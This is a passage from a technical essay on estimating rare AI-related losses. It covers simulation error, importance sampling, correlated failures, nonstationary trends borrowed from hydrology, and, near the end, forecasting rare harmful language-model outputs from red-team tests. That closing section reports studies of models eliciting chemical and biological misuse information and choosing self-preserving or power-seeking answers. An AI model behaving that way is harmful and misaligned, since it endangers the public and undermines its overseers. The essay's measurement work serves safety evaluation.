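When p is small, the relative standard error is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of runs in which the event happens. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 such runs, however rare the event is. If p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs in total. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of the true value, the analyst needs about 384 million.

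The formula has no term for the model's complexity. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call this the main strength of plain Monte Carlo, because many other numerical methods break down when a model has many random inputs. But the time per run does depend on the model. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (2009) notes that this time grows in proportion to the number of events in a year.

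With 100,000 runs, the catalogue's 26% has a 95% simulation error of only 0.3 percentage points. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) simulates 250,000 years of bank losses. Losses in about 250 of those years would exceed the 1-in-1,000-year level used in international bank capital rules, so an estimate of the probability of exceeding that level would have a relative error of about 6%.

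Under the catalogue's model, a $1 trillion loss has a probability of about 1 in 19,000 next year. Estimating that probability with a 10% relative error takes about 1.9 million runs, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, though the fitted curve may not be accurate for losses that large. Plain simulation becomes impractical when each run is slow, for example when it has to calculate how a whole building responds to an earthquake.

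### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by drawing from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each outcome gets a weight of p(x)/q(x):

> estimate = (sum of the weights of the runs in which the event happened) / N

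Suppose the event is that eight fair dice all land on six. The probability is (1/6)⁸, or about 1 in 1.7 million, so 10,000 throws would almost certainly never show it. Now simulate dice loaded to land on six half the time. All eight land on six in 1 throw out of 256, or about 39 times in 10,000. Each of those throws gets a weight of

> (1/6)⁸ / (1/2)⁸ = 1/6,561

and 39/6,561/10,000 is about 1 in 1.7 million, as it should be. The relative error is 16%. Plain simulation would need about 66 million throws to do as well.

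Beck and Zuev show that the ideal distribution is the original one restricted to the rare event. In the example, that means dice that always land on six. A single throw would then give the exact answer, but its weight is (1/6)⁸, the number the analyst was trying to find, so in practice analysts can only try to approximate this ideal.

Loading the dice too heavily can ruin the estimate. Suppose the event is at least seven sixes in a throw of eight dice. With fair dice, 41 equally likely outcomes qualify, of which 40 have exactly seven sixes and one has eight. If the analyst loads each die to land on six 99.99% of the time, nearly every throw shows eight sixes, and there is a 45% chance that 1,000 throws will include none with exactly seven. In that case, the estimate would be 41 times too low, and the calculated error would be zero because every throw had the same weight.

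*A Koopman framework for rare event simulation in stochastic differential equations* (2021) finds this pattern in a test problem where 1.6% of ordinary runs reach the rare event. Pushing the runs towards the event reduces the variance at first, but pushing them too far increases it again, because a few runs get very large weights. The paper's rule of thumb is to push until about half the runs reach the event.

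Good sampling distributions are hard to find for models with many random inputs, so Beck and Zuev also describe *subset simulation*, which splits a rare event into less rare steps. To find the severity that one run in a million exceeds, the analyst finds the level that a tenth of runs exceed, generates new runs above that level, finds the level that a tenth of those exceed, and continues until there are six levels. By their formula, this takes about 800 times fewer runs than plain simulation. Researchers have also adapted importance sampling to estimate how often language models produce rare harmful outputs.

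### Separating simulation error from parameter uncertainty

More runs would make the catalogue's 26% more precise but no more reliable, because the rate and the severity curve come from only 53 losses. The table gives 95% ranges for the chance of at least one loss above $1 billion next year, depending on what varies:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws, with 100,000 runs | 25.4% to 26.0% |
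| The rate, from 18 to 52 losses | 16% to 40% |
| The tail shape ξ, from 0.32 to 1.28, with σ fixed | 0.4% to 69% |
| The rate, σ and ξ together | about 1% to 70% |

The last range is almost the same as the one for ξ alone, because holding σ fixed exaggerates the effect of ξ and this roughly offsets leaving out the other uncertainties. The last row assumes normally distributed estimation errors. The profile-likelihood interval from the severity fit, which does not assume this, gives 3% to 73% with the rate held at 30.4.

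To report simulation error and parameter uncertainty separately, the analyst can use *nested simulation*. An outer loop draws, say, 1,000 sets of parameters. For each set, an inner loop simulates 1,000 years and calculates the share with a loss above $1 billion. This produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each set of parameters.

The simulated probabilities vary almost entirely because the parameters are uncertain. For the catalogue, the probabilities would have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across parameter sets. If the true probability for one set is 26%, the inner loop estimates it with a standard error of 1.4 points. Simulating 100,000 years per set would reduce that error to 0.14 points, but the standard deviation across sets would remain about 19 points.

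The six-step algorithm has only one loop because it draws new parameters for every simulated year. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) explains that the simulated total therefore reflects both the randomness of events and the uncertainty about the parameters. For the catalogue, this gives a single probability of about 28%. That is the right number for a bet on next year, but it doesn't show how poorly the analyst knows the underlying risk. The probability of heads would be the same for a coin known to have a 28% chance as for one drawn at random from a box of coins whose chances range from 1% to 70% and average 28%.

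Averaging over the parameters raises the catalogue's estimate of the chance of a loss above $1 billion next year only slightly, from 26% to 28%. The relative increase is much larger at higher thresholds. The chance of a loss above $100 billion is about 0.1% with the best-fitting parameters, but about 0.4% when the algorithm draws them. Most of the extra probability comes from the minority of draws in which ξ is above 1.

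*Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* describes skipping step 1 as common practice in banking and warns that it can seriously understate how much capital a bank needs. The paper finds that when losses vary a lot in size, accounting for even a 5% standard error in the parameters can substantially raise the capital estimate. In the catalogue, the standard errors are 26% for σ and 31% for ξ.

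### Losses with a common cause

Steps 2 and 3 draw the losses independently, even though many businesses use the same model. Trout and colleagues give other reasons losses could occur together. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, a bug in a popular application reaches all its customers, and one court ruling can make thousands of businesses liable for harms that previously cost them nothing.

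Suppose 1,000 businesses use one AI model, and each can lose $1 million in a year. In a normal year, each has a 1% chance of a loss. But there is also a 2% chance that the provider releases a faulty update, in which case each business has a 50% chance of a loss. The average chance for each business is

> 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

An analyst who knew only this average and assumed independence would get the expected number of losses exactly right and the worst years badly wrong:

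| | Independent losses | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Losses in a typical year | about 20 | about 10 |
| 1-in-100-year number of losses | about 31 | about 500 |
| Chance of more than 100 losses | practically zero | 2% |

An insurer that set aside $31 million for a 1-in-100 year would face claims of about $500 million after a faulty update. Its past claims might not reveal this risk, because a five-year record has a 90% chance of containing no faulty update. Such a record would show about 10 losses a year, half the true average.

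More customers don't solve the problem. If losses are independent, the average loss per customer has a standard deviation of about $4,400 with 1,000 customers and $440 with 100,000. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the shared case. If a common failure has probability q, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

> q(1 − q) × (mean loss with the failure − mean loss without it)²

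The variance here is 0.02 × 0.98 × ($500,000 − $10,000)², so the standard deviation is about $69,000 however many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for such failures. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently rely on exclusions and on limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

The 50% in the example could be much too high. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same few providers, so an analyst has to guess both the 2% and the 50%.

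A common cause is easy to add to the simulation once the analyst has chosen the numbers. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes several methods. In a *common shock* model, some events hit several groups at once. If two industries each average 10 losses a year, four of them from shared events, the correlation between their yearly counts is 0.4. In a *common factor* model, one random number drawn for the whole year represents a condition such as how hostile the courts are, and it raises or lowers both the number and the size of losses.

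The paper reports that linking only the counts, even perfectly, has little effect on how closely the yearly totals move together. This makes sense for heavy-tailed losses, since the total depends mostly on the size of the largest few. The faulty update has a large effect because it multiplies the number of losses by 50. If a common cause makes moderately more losses happen at once, the more important question is whether it also makes them larger.

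A different shortcut is to estimate each group's loss in a bad year separately and add the results. International bank capital rules require this unless the bank can justify its estimates of correlation. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* warns that the sum of the 1-in-1,000-year losses can be too low, even though adding them amounts to assuming that every group has its bad year at the same time.

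For example, suppose two independent groups have identical heavy-tailed losses, each with a 1-in-1,000-year loss of L. When their combined loss is extreme, it is usually because one group had an extreme loss, so the combined loss is about twice as likely as one group's loss to exceed any very high level. The combined 1-in-1,000-year loss is then about 2^ξ × L. With ξ = 0.8 this is 1.74L, which is below the 2L from adding the two groups' 1-in-1,000-year losses, but with ξ = 1.28, the top of the catalogue's range, it is 2.43L.

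If the catalogue counts all the harm from a defect as one loss, that loss's severity already includes the effect of the common cause, so drawing losses independently is more reasonable. Counting losses this way doesn't account for an adverse court ruling, which would make many separate losses more expensive in the same year.

### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

All of these probabilities assume that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the calculated probability is very low. Let X be the catastrophe. Then

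> P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

A risk report supplies only the first probability on the right. Suppose it is one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it did:

> 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The result is 11 times the report's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure were a thousand times smaller, the result would fall by only about a tenth.

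A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

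"Probing the Improbable" splits an argument into its background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. For the catalogue, extreme value theory is mathematically secure, but the model is much less so because it assumes that losses follow one unchanging severity curve all the way to $1 billion. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate for the purpose, the model 90% and the code 98%, the chance that all three hold is about 88%.

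A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But if the calculated probability is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the estimate. For the catalogue's 26%, it could move the estimate either way. With a 12% chance of a flaw, the total is between 23% and 35%, whatever the probability under a flaw.

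An analyst who fits an exponential severity curve is in a very different position. With σ at $20 million, the chance of a billion-dollar loss next year is about 10⁻²⁰ under that model. If there is a 1% chance that the tail has ξ = 0.8 instead, the overall probability is about 0.26%, and the exponential model contributes practically nothing to it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to particle physics, where Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that a court should ask how likely such a number is to be wrong.

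The more serious reply is that the probability under a flaw is a guess. In the one-in-a-million example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 gives a total probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, almost the same as the report's figure, while raising it to 1 in 10 gives 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use. The formula therefore can't make an unreliable estimate reliable. It is more useful when the analyst can name the likely flaw and calculate its effect, as with the exponential curve.

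The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how unlikely a disaster must be if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They say somebody should give a reason to believe it is that low, though they don't claim to know that it is higher.

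A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the total probability. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the one-in-a-million example falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. But two severity curves fitted to the catalogue's 53 losses wouldn't count as independent arguments, since missing or misclassified losses would affect both.

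## Projecting the risk over several years

The example catalogue gives a 26% chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in year 6. To get the chance over five years, the analyst needs an expected number of losses for each year from 6 to 10. The fitted severity curve stays the same, so the answer depends mostly on whether the number of losses keeps growing.

### What happens to the one-in-100-year loss

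Under the fitted model, there is a 1% chance of a loss above about $15 billion in year 6. If the process were stationary, this would be the one-in-100-year loss in every sense. The chance would be 1% in any year, and the average wait would be 100 years. The chance over any longer period would also follow from the yearly one. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) gives the usual formula for independent years:

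> P(at least one in N years) = 1 − (1 − 1/100)^N

This is 10% over ten years, 26% over 30 and 63% over 100.

If the number of losses instead keeps growing by 50% a year, the expected number of losses above $15 billion is 0.01 in year 6, 0.015 in year 7 and 0.38 in year 15, so "one in 100 years" describes only year 6. The average wait from the start of year 6 is about 9 years, and the chance of at least one such loss within ten years is about 67%.

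The same thing happens more slowly with floods. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of a flood that would occur on average once in 100 years in the climate of 2015, once in 90 years in the climate of 2065, and once in 70 years in the climate of 2100. An engineer therefore has to know when a dike will be in use, as well as for how long.

### Three replacements

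Let λₜ(x) be the tail frequency above x in the t-th year from now.

The *expected waiting time* is the average number of years until the first loss above x, counting the year in which it happens:

> 1 + exp(−λ₁) + exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)) + exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)) + …

Each exponential is the chance that no such loss has happened by the end of that year.

The *level with one expected exceedance in m years* is the x for which

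> λ₁(x) + λ₂(x) + … + λₘ(x) = 1

Sawadogo and Barro (2021), in *Modeling space-time trends and dependence in extreme precipitations of Burkina Faso*, use both of these definitions for rainfall.

The *design life level*, which Rootzén and Katz propose, starts from a period and an acceptable probability p. It is the x for which

> 1 − exp(−(λ₁(x) + λ₂(x) + … + λₘ(x))) = p

Here are the results for the catalogue over years 6 to 10, with growth of 50% a year. In the first row, the analyst ignores the growth and uses the level that losses have a one-in-five chance of exceeding in year 6.

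| Definition | Level | Chance of a larger loss in years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-five-year loss at year 6's rate | $1.3 billion | 95% |
| One expected exceedance in five years | $3.0 billion | 63% |
| Expected waiting time of five years | $3.4 billion | 57% |
| Design life level with p = 5% | $32 billion | 5% |

A drawback of the expected waiting time is that it depends on what happens after the period of interest. If growth stopped after year 10, the expected wait for a loss above $3.4 billion would rise from 5 to 5.7 years, even though the forecast for years 6 to 10 would be the same. In Rootzén and Katz's example of a dike, the typical yearly maximum water level and its spread both grow by 0.2% a year. The water has a 5% chance of rising above 11.5 metres between 2015 and 2064. The expected wait for such a flood is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it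 stops in 2064.

The expected wait also depends on when it starts, as Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025) point out in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*. For the $15 billion loss, it is 9 years from the start of year 6 but less than 5 years from the start of year 11.

The level expected to be exceeded once during the period doesn't depend on later years, but the probability of exceeding it at least once is always about 63% (1 − exp(−1)). Rootzén and Katz consider that probability completely unacceptable if an exceedance means a catastrophe.

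The design life level lets the user choose the probability. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) uses a version of it for offshore wind farms meant to last 30 years. A farm with a constant 1% chance of failure each year would have a 74% chance of surviving that long, so the paper estimates the wave conditions that give the same 74% chance in a changing climate.

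The final year can be riskier than the others even when the probability over the whole period is low, so Rootzén and Katz also define a level whose chance of being exceeded stays below a limit in every year. For the catalogue, the level with at most a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year from 6 to 10 is $55 billion, compared with $15 billion for year 6 alone. An insurer that renews its policies annually can reprice them as the risk grows, so it mainly needs next year's figure. A regulator who fixes a capital requirement for five years needs one of the longer-term figures.

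### The catalogue's five-year answer

For a fixed level such as $1 billion, the calculation is simpler. Multiplying the expected number of losses above $10 million over the five years by the exceedance probability of 0.0098 gives the expected number above $1 billion, which is then converted to the probability of at least one. The table shows the results under three assumptions about the rate.

| Losses above $10 million | Expected over five years | Expected above $1 billion | Chance of at least one, next year | Chance of at least one, five years |
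|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 a year, the five-year average | 53 | 0.52 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 a year, as in year 5 | 100 | 0.98 | 18% | 62% |
| Growing by 50% a year from year 5 | 398 | 3.9 | 26% | 98% |

The choice of assumption matters much more over five years than over one. Assuming continued growth instead of the five-year average makes the expected number of billion-dollar losses about three times as high for next year and 7.5 times as high over five years. The probabilities show less of this difference because they can't go above 100%, so the expected number is worth reporting alongside them.

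If growth continues, the annual chance of at least one billion-dollar loss rises from 26% in year 6 to 77% in year 10. The expected number of such losses over these five years is 3.9, with nearly two-thirds falling in years 9 and 10, for which the catalogue provides the least evidence. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 losses a year fits the five recorded counts just as well, but it gives an expected 1.9 such losses over the same period and an 86% chance of at least one.

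All these figures use the best-fitting severity curve, but the profile-likelihood interval for the exceedance probability runs from about 0.001 to 0.043. Across that interval, the five-year chance ranges from 5% to 90% at the average rate, and from 33% to almost 100% if growth continues. So even an analyst who knew exactly how many losses to expect couldn't estimate the five-year chance precisely.

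A simulation over several years should draw the uncertain parameters once for each simulated history and keep them for every year of that history. Suppose there are 20 losses a year, and the probability that a loss exceeds a billion dollars (the exceedance probability) is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.02. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is then 2% or 33%, or about 17% on average. If the simulation draws the exceedance probability once per history, the five-year chance is 48%. If it draws a new one every year, the five-year chance is 62%. The higher figure is wrong because an analyst who has the severity curve wrong this year will have it wrong in the same direction next year.

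### The dispute in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued for years about whether to fit trends to records of extreme events. In "Stationarity Is Dead" (2008), which Rootzén and Katz cite, Milly and colleagues argued that water managers could no longer assume that the past was representative of the future. Practice changed slowly. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) criticized planners for still zoning floodplains around concepts like the 100-year flood. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges all assumed stationarity, and only mean sea level was routinely treated as changing. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates may be biased and flood defences may be the wrong height.

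Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reply that a trend model can easily be worse. It assumes that the fitted trend will hold for the whole life of the structure, so the trend should have a well-defined mechanism behind it, supported by information from outside the record. If the analyst picks a trend only because it fits, that choice adds uncertainty. They rework three published examples from American rivers with confidence intervals. They conclude that when the form of the trend is uncertain, analysts should keep a stationary model and allow for the tendency of high years to follow high years.

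That tendency makes trends hard to recognise. A river can have several wet decades and then several dry ones without any lasting change in its climate, and a 30-year record might cover only the rising part. Koutsoyiannis adds in *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools* (2008) that stationarity is a property of the mathematical model, not of the measurements. In *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014), Koutsoyiannis and Montanari point to longer records in which upward trends later turned downward. They also warn that trend models can predict worse than simpler stationary ones while giving an illusion of greater certainty.

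The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rootzén and Katz, who want to replace the return period, acknowledge that different trends can look almost the same over the record and then diverge. Their estimates are also very uncertain. From 75 years of rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia, they estimate that the largest daily rainfall between 2011 and 2060 has a 5% chance of exceeding 121 mm. The standard error of the 121 mm figure is 36 mm.

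### False trends in wave heights

Researchers can use climate models to test how often a trend model finds a change that isn't there. *Uncertainties in estimating the effect of climate change on 100-year return value* (Ewans and Jonathan, 2022) used a 700-year simulation of the climate before industrialisation, with no human influence to cause a trend. It examined significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of waves, at sites east of Madagascar and south of Australia.

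They first fitted stationary models to short stretches of the simulation. The 95% interval for the 100-year wave height was about 5 metres wide with 20 years of data, and still about 3 metres wide with 100 years. About 70% of the estimates from 20-year stretches fell outside the 95% interval calculated from all 700 years.

They then fitted models with a linear trend to stretches of 86 to 165 years. Changes of as much as 3 metres in the 100-year level, up or down, were not unusual, even though the underlying climate was steady. Their best estimate is that climate change will lower the level by about 0.5 metres east of Madagascar and raise it by 0.5 to 1 metre south of Australia between 1979 and 2100. The false changes could therefore be three to six times as large as the real effect.

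A trend shows up in long-range projections if it is strong enough. *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (Leach, Ewans and Jonathan, 2025) estimated how 100-year levels would change between 2025 and 2125 in seven climate models. For the highest daily temperature anywhere on Earth, the expected increase was about 9°C under high emissions, and the probability of some increase was close to 1. For the highest daily wind speed, the models typically gave changes of around 5 metres per second in either direction, and the probability of an increase was between 42% and 58%, depending on emissions.

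Leach and colleagues also found trends in averages easier to identify than trends in extremes. Extreme temperatures changed mostly because the general level shifted, and there was little evidence that the shape of the tail changed. This supports letting the rate of AI losses vary while keeping ξ constant, at least as a starting point. It doesn't show that ξ is constant for AI, since no physical law connects the two cases.

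### Which side is right about AI incidents

AI incidents have a much stronger trend than waves do, and the five counts in the example catalogue were enough to reject a constant rate. Businesses also use AI more each year, which is a reason to expect a trend that doesn't depend on the record. Milly and colleagues' position is therefore clearly the better one for the past five years.

Serinaldi and Kilsby say that the mechanism behind a trend should hold for the whole forecast period. If use drives the growth, projecting 50% a year for five more years assumes use will be 7.6 times as high in year 10 as in year 5. That may happen, but the catalogue provides no evidence that it will. Trends in AI can also reverse quickly, as the trend in jailbreak prompts did when OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023.

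Serinaldi and Kilsby are also right that the trend adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for the catalogue's growth rate was 21% to 85% a year, which puts the expected number of billion-dollar losses in the next five years anywhere from 1.4 to 12. Holding the rate at year 5's level gives a much narrower range of 0.6 to 1.5, which reflects only the uncertainty about that level. But this range is correct only if growth stops immediately. If growth continues at 50% a year, the true value is 3.9, far outside the range. The analyst should therefore present a constant rate of 20 as a scenario too.

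Hydrologists and climate scientists have also had to deal with changes in reporting. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (Carney, Kantz and Nicol, 2021) fits an exponential trend to the yearly number of long-lasting Atlantic storms since 1851, whereas an earlier model assumed a constant 5.45 a year. Some researchers think early counts were low because too few ships were around to see every storm. Carney and colleagues found that the rise continued after 1965, when they expect ship traffic to have been steady, and that it also appeared among storms that reached land. Neither check rules out other explanations, such as an unusually quiet period in the 1980s.

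An analyst of AI incidents can make a similar check by counting only losses that were always hard to miss, such as those large enough that a listed company had to disclose them. The result could change the five-year forecast a lot. If 27 losses above $10 million happened every year and only the reporting improved, the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 23% in any one year and 73% over five years. The fitted trend gives a similar chance for next year but 98% over five years.

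### Use or capability in place of calendar time

A trend in calendar time treats the passing of years as if it caused losses. The alternative is to use *covariates*, measured quantities that might explain the rate:

> log μₜ = a + b × log(useₜ) + c × capabilityₜ

The coefficient b gives the effect of use, and setting it to 1 is the same as treating use as an offset. The coefficient c gives the effect of a one-point rise on a scale of AI capability. The sign of c isn't obvious in advance, since a more capable system may make fewer mistakes on each task but be given larger tasks.

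Covariates provide the kind of outside reason that Serinaldi and Kilsby ask for, and they let the forecast change if growth in use slows. Suppose use grew by 50% a year during the catalogue's five years. A model with use as its only covariate then fits the counts exactly as well as one with only calendar time. If use grows by only 10% a year from now on, and losses stay proportional to use, the first model gives a 74% chance of a billion-dollar loss over the next five years, while the calendar model still gives 98%.

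The catalogue can't show which model is right, because use rose as time passed. It also can't separate the effects of use and capability if both rose steadily. Many combinations of b and c would then fit almost equally well, but they would give different forecasts as soon as one covariate grew faster than the other. Data from several industries that adopted the same systems at different times would help, because use would differ between industries while capability was the same.

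Covariates are safest when their future values lie within the range of past ones. In Carney and colleagues' hurricane model, the distribution of a storm's lowest central pressure depends partly on the storm's latitude and duration, and most future storms will resemble past ones in both. AI capability has been rising so fast that even a one-year forecast probably needs capability values above any in the data used to fit the model.

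Use itself is hard to extrapolate. If it keeps growing by 50% a year, it will be about 38 times its year 1 level in year 10, while the highest level in the record is about 5 times that of year 1. The estimate of b is close to 1, but its 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.5. Over that interval, the expected number of losses above $10 million in year 10 ranges from about 40 to 570. Fixing b at 1 removes most of that spread, but assumes that losses will stay proportional to use far beyond the range where anyone has checked.

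The shape of the relationship between capability and risk may also change. A small improvement might have little effect until companies let agents move money without approval, and then losses could jump. A coefficient fitted to earlier years would not reflect that jump. The capability scale can also fail, because a test that the best systems already pass can't measure further improvement.

The analyst also has to forecast the covariates. Climate scientists usually do this with scenarios. For example, Leach and colleagues estimate that the expected rise in the 100-year temperature level is about 2°C under low emissions, 4°C under medium emissions and 9°C under high emissions. An AI forecast could use scenarios for slow, medium and fast growth in use. Combining the scenarios into a single probability requires estimating how likely each one is. An analyst who can only defend a limit on how much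 the rate will drift could calculate bounds on the probability instead.

Rootzén and Katz recommend changing the assumptions to see how much the result changes, and planning from the start to update it. In the catalogue, one more year of data could do much to decide between a constant rate and continued growth. If the true rate is still 20, the chance of a count of 30 or more in year 6 is only about 2%. If growth has continued, the chance of a count of 20 or fewer is about 3%. The extra year would be little help in predicting whether growth will last until year 10.

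## Estimating rare failures from tests instead of records

An incident record only grows when AI systems fail in use. An analyst can also run a system many times before its release, measure how often it fails, and extrapolate to the amount of use it will get. This estimate describes the current system instead of its predecessors, and it doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident.

Rare failures are hard to measure in tests because tests include far fewer responses than models produce in use. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a failure with a probability of one in a million can happen thousands of times a day at that scale. They estimate that measuring a probability of about 1 in 100,000 by direct sampling takes around a million responses.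 That sample would contain only about ten failures, so the relative error would still be about 32%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test query (a request sent to the model). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It shows how close the query came to causing a failure, even if none occurred in the test.

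The more queries people send, the higher the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. To forecast how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score:

> ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Scores can take any value, so extending a straight line through them never gives a probability above 1. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the share S with a score above ψ follows

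> log S = aψ + b

This is the ξ = 0 case of extreme value theory, applied to scores instead of losses. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with more training, which is suggestive but not a proof. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

> ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

and converting it back gives an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

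Here is an invented example. An analyst tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores give a = −4.605 and b = −16.12. The score then rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in n:

| Number of queries, n | Score that one query in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 0.19 |

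Only the first two rows are within the range of the test. If the analyst had sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 0.1%. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will typically include one query that produces a failure in about 7% of its responses.

Most queries are much safer than that. Averaged over the fitted line, the probability of failure is about 6.2 per million queries, so 100,000 queries should produce 0.62 failures, with a 46% chance of at least one. Nearly 90% of those expected failures come from queries above the 1-in-1,000 level, where the test has almost no data. The slope is also uncertain because it is fitted to only ten points. If the score rises by 0.35 per tenfold increase instead of 0.5, the 7% estimate falls to 2.5%, and if it rises by 0.65, the estimate increases to 13%.

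### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of both from before safety training, all from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any responses. They compared their forecasts, which use only the ten highest scores, with those from a log-normal fit, which uses the average and spread of all the scores.

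Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method usually gives a reasonable estimate but is sometimes far off, and the analyst can't tell in advance which forecasts will fail.

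In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for useful harmful information. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had small errors, but such answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

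These extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set of queries too. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion queries in use would cover six orders of magnitude.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in a public data set of chatbot conversations. A response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, they used 250 prompts to forecast the risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but it involved forecasting for fewer than ten times as many prompts as they had started with.

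They trace the errors to three causes. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast will be too low.

In the invented example, suppose the model fails half the time on a type of query that makes up one in 20,000. The 1,000 test queries would have a 95% chance of including none of these. The 100,000 queries in use would include about five, which would add 2.5 expected failures to the forecast of 0.62. The forecast would therefore miss four-fifths of the expected failures, even if the line fit the test scores perfectly.

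Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its riskiest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The method could help a developer who can retrain the model, but not an outside analyst who has to assess it as it is.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Calculating the probability of one specific sentence takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Sampling full responses includes them but takes much more compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed by using importance sampling. They sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct the estimate for the change.

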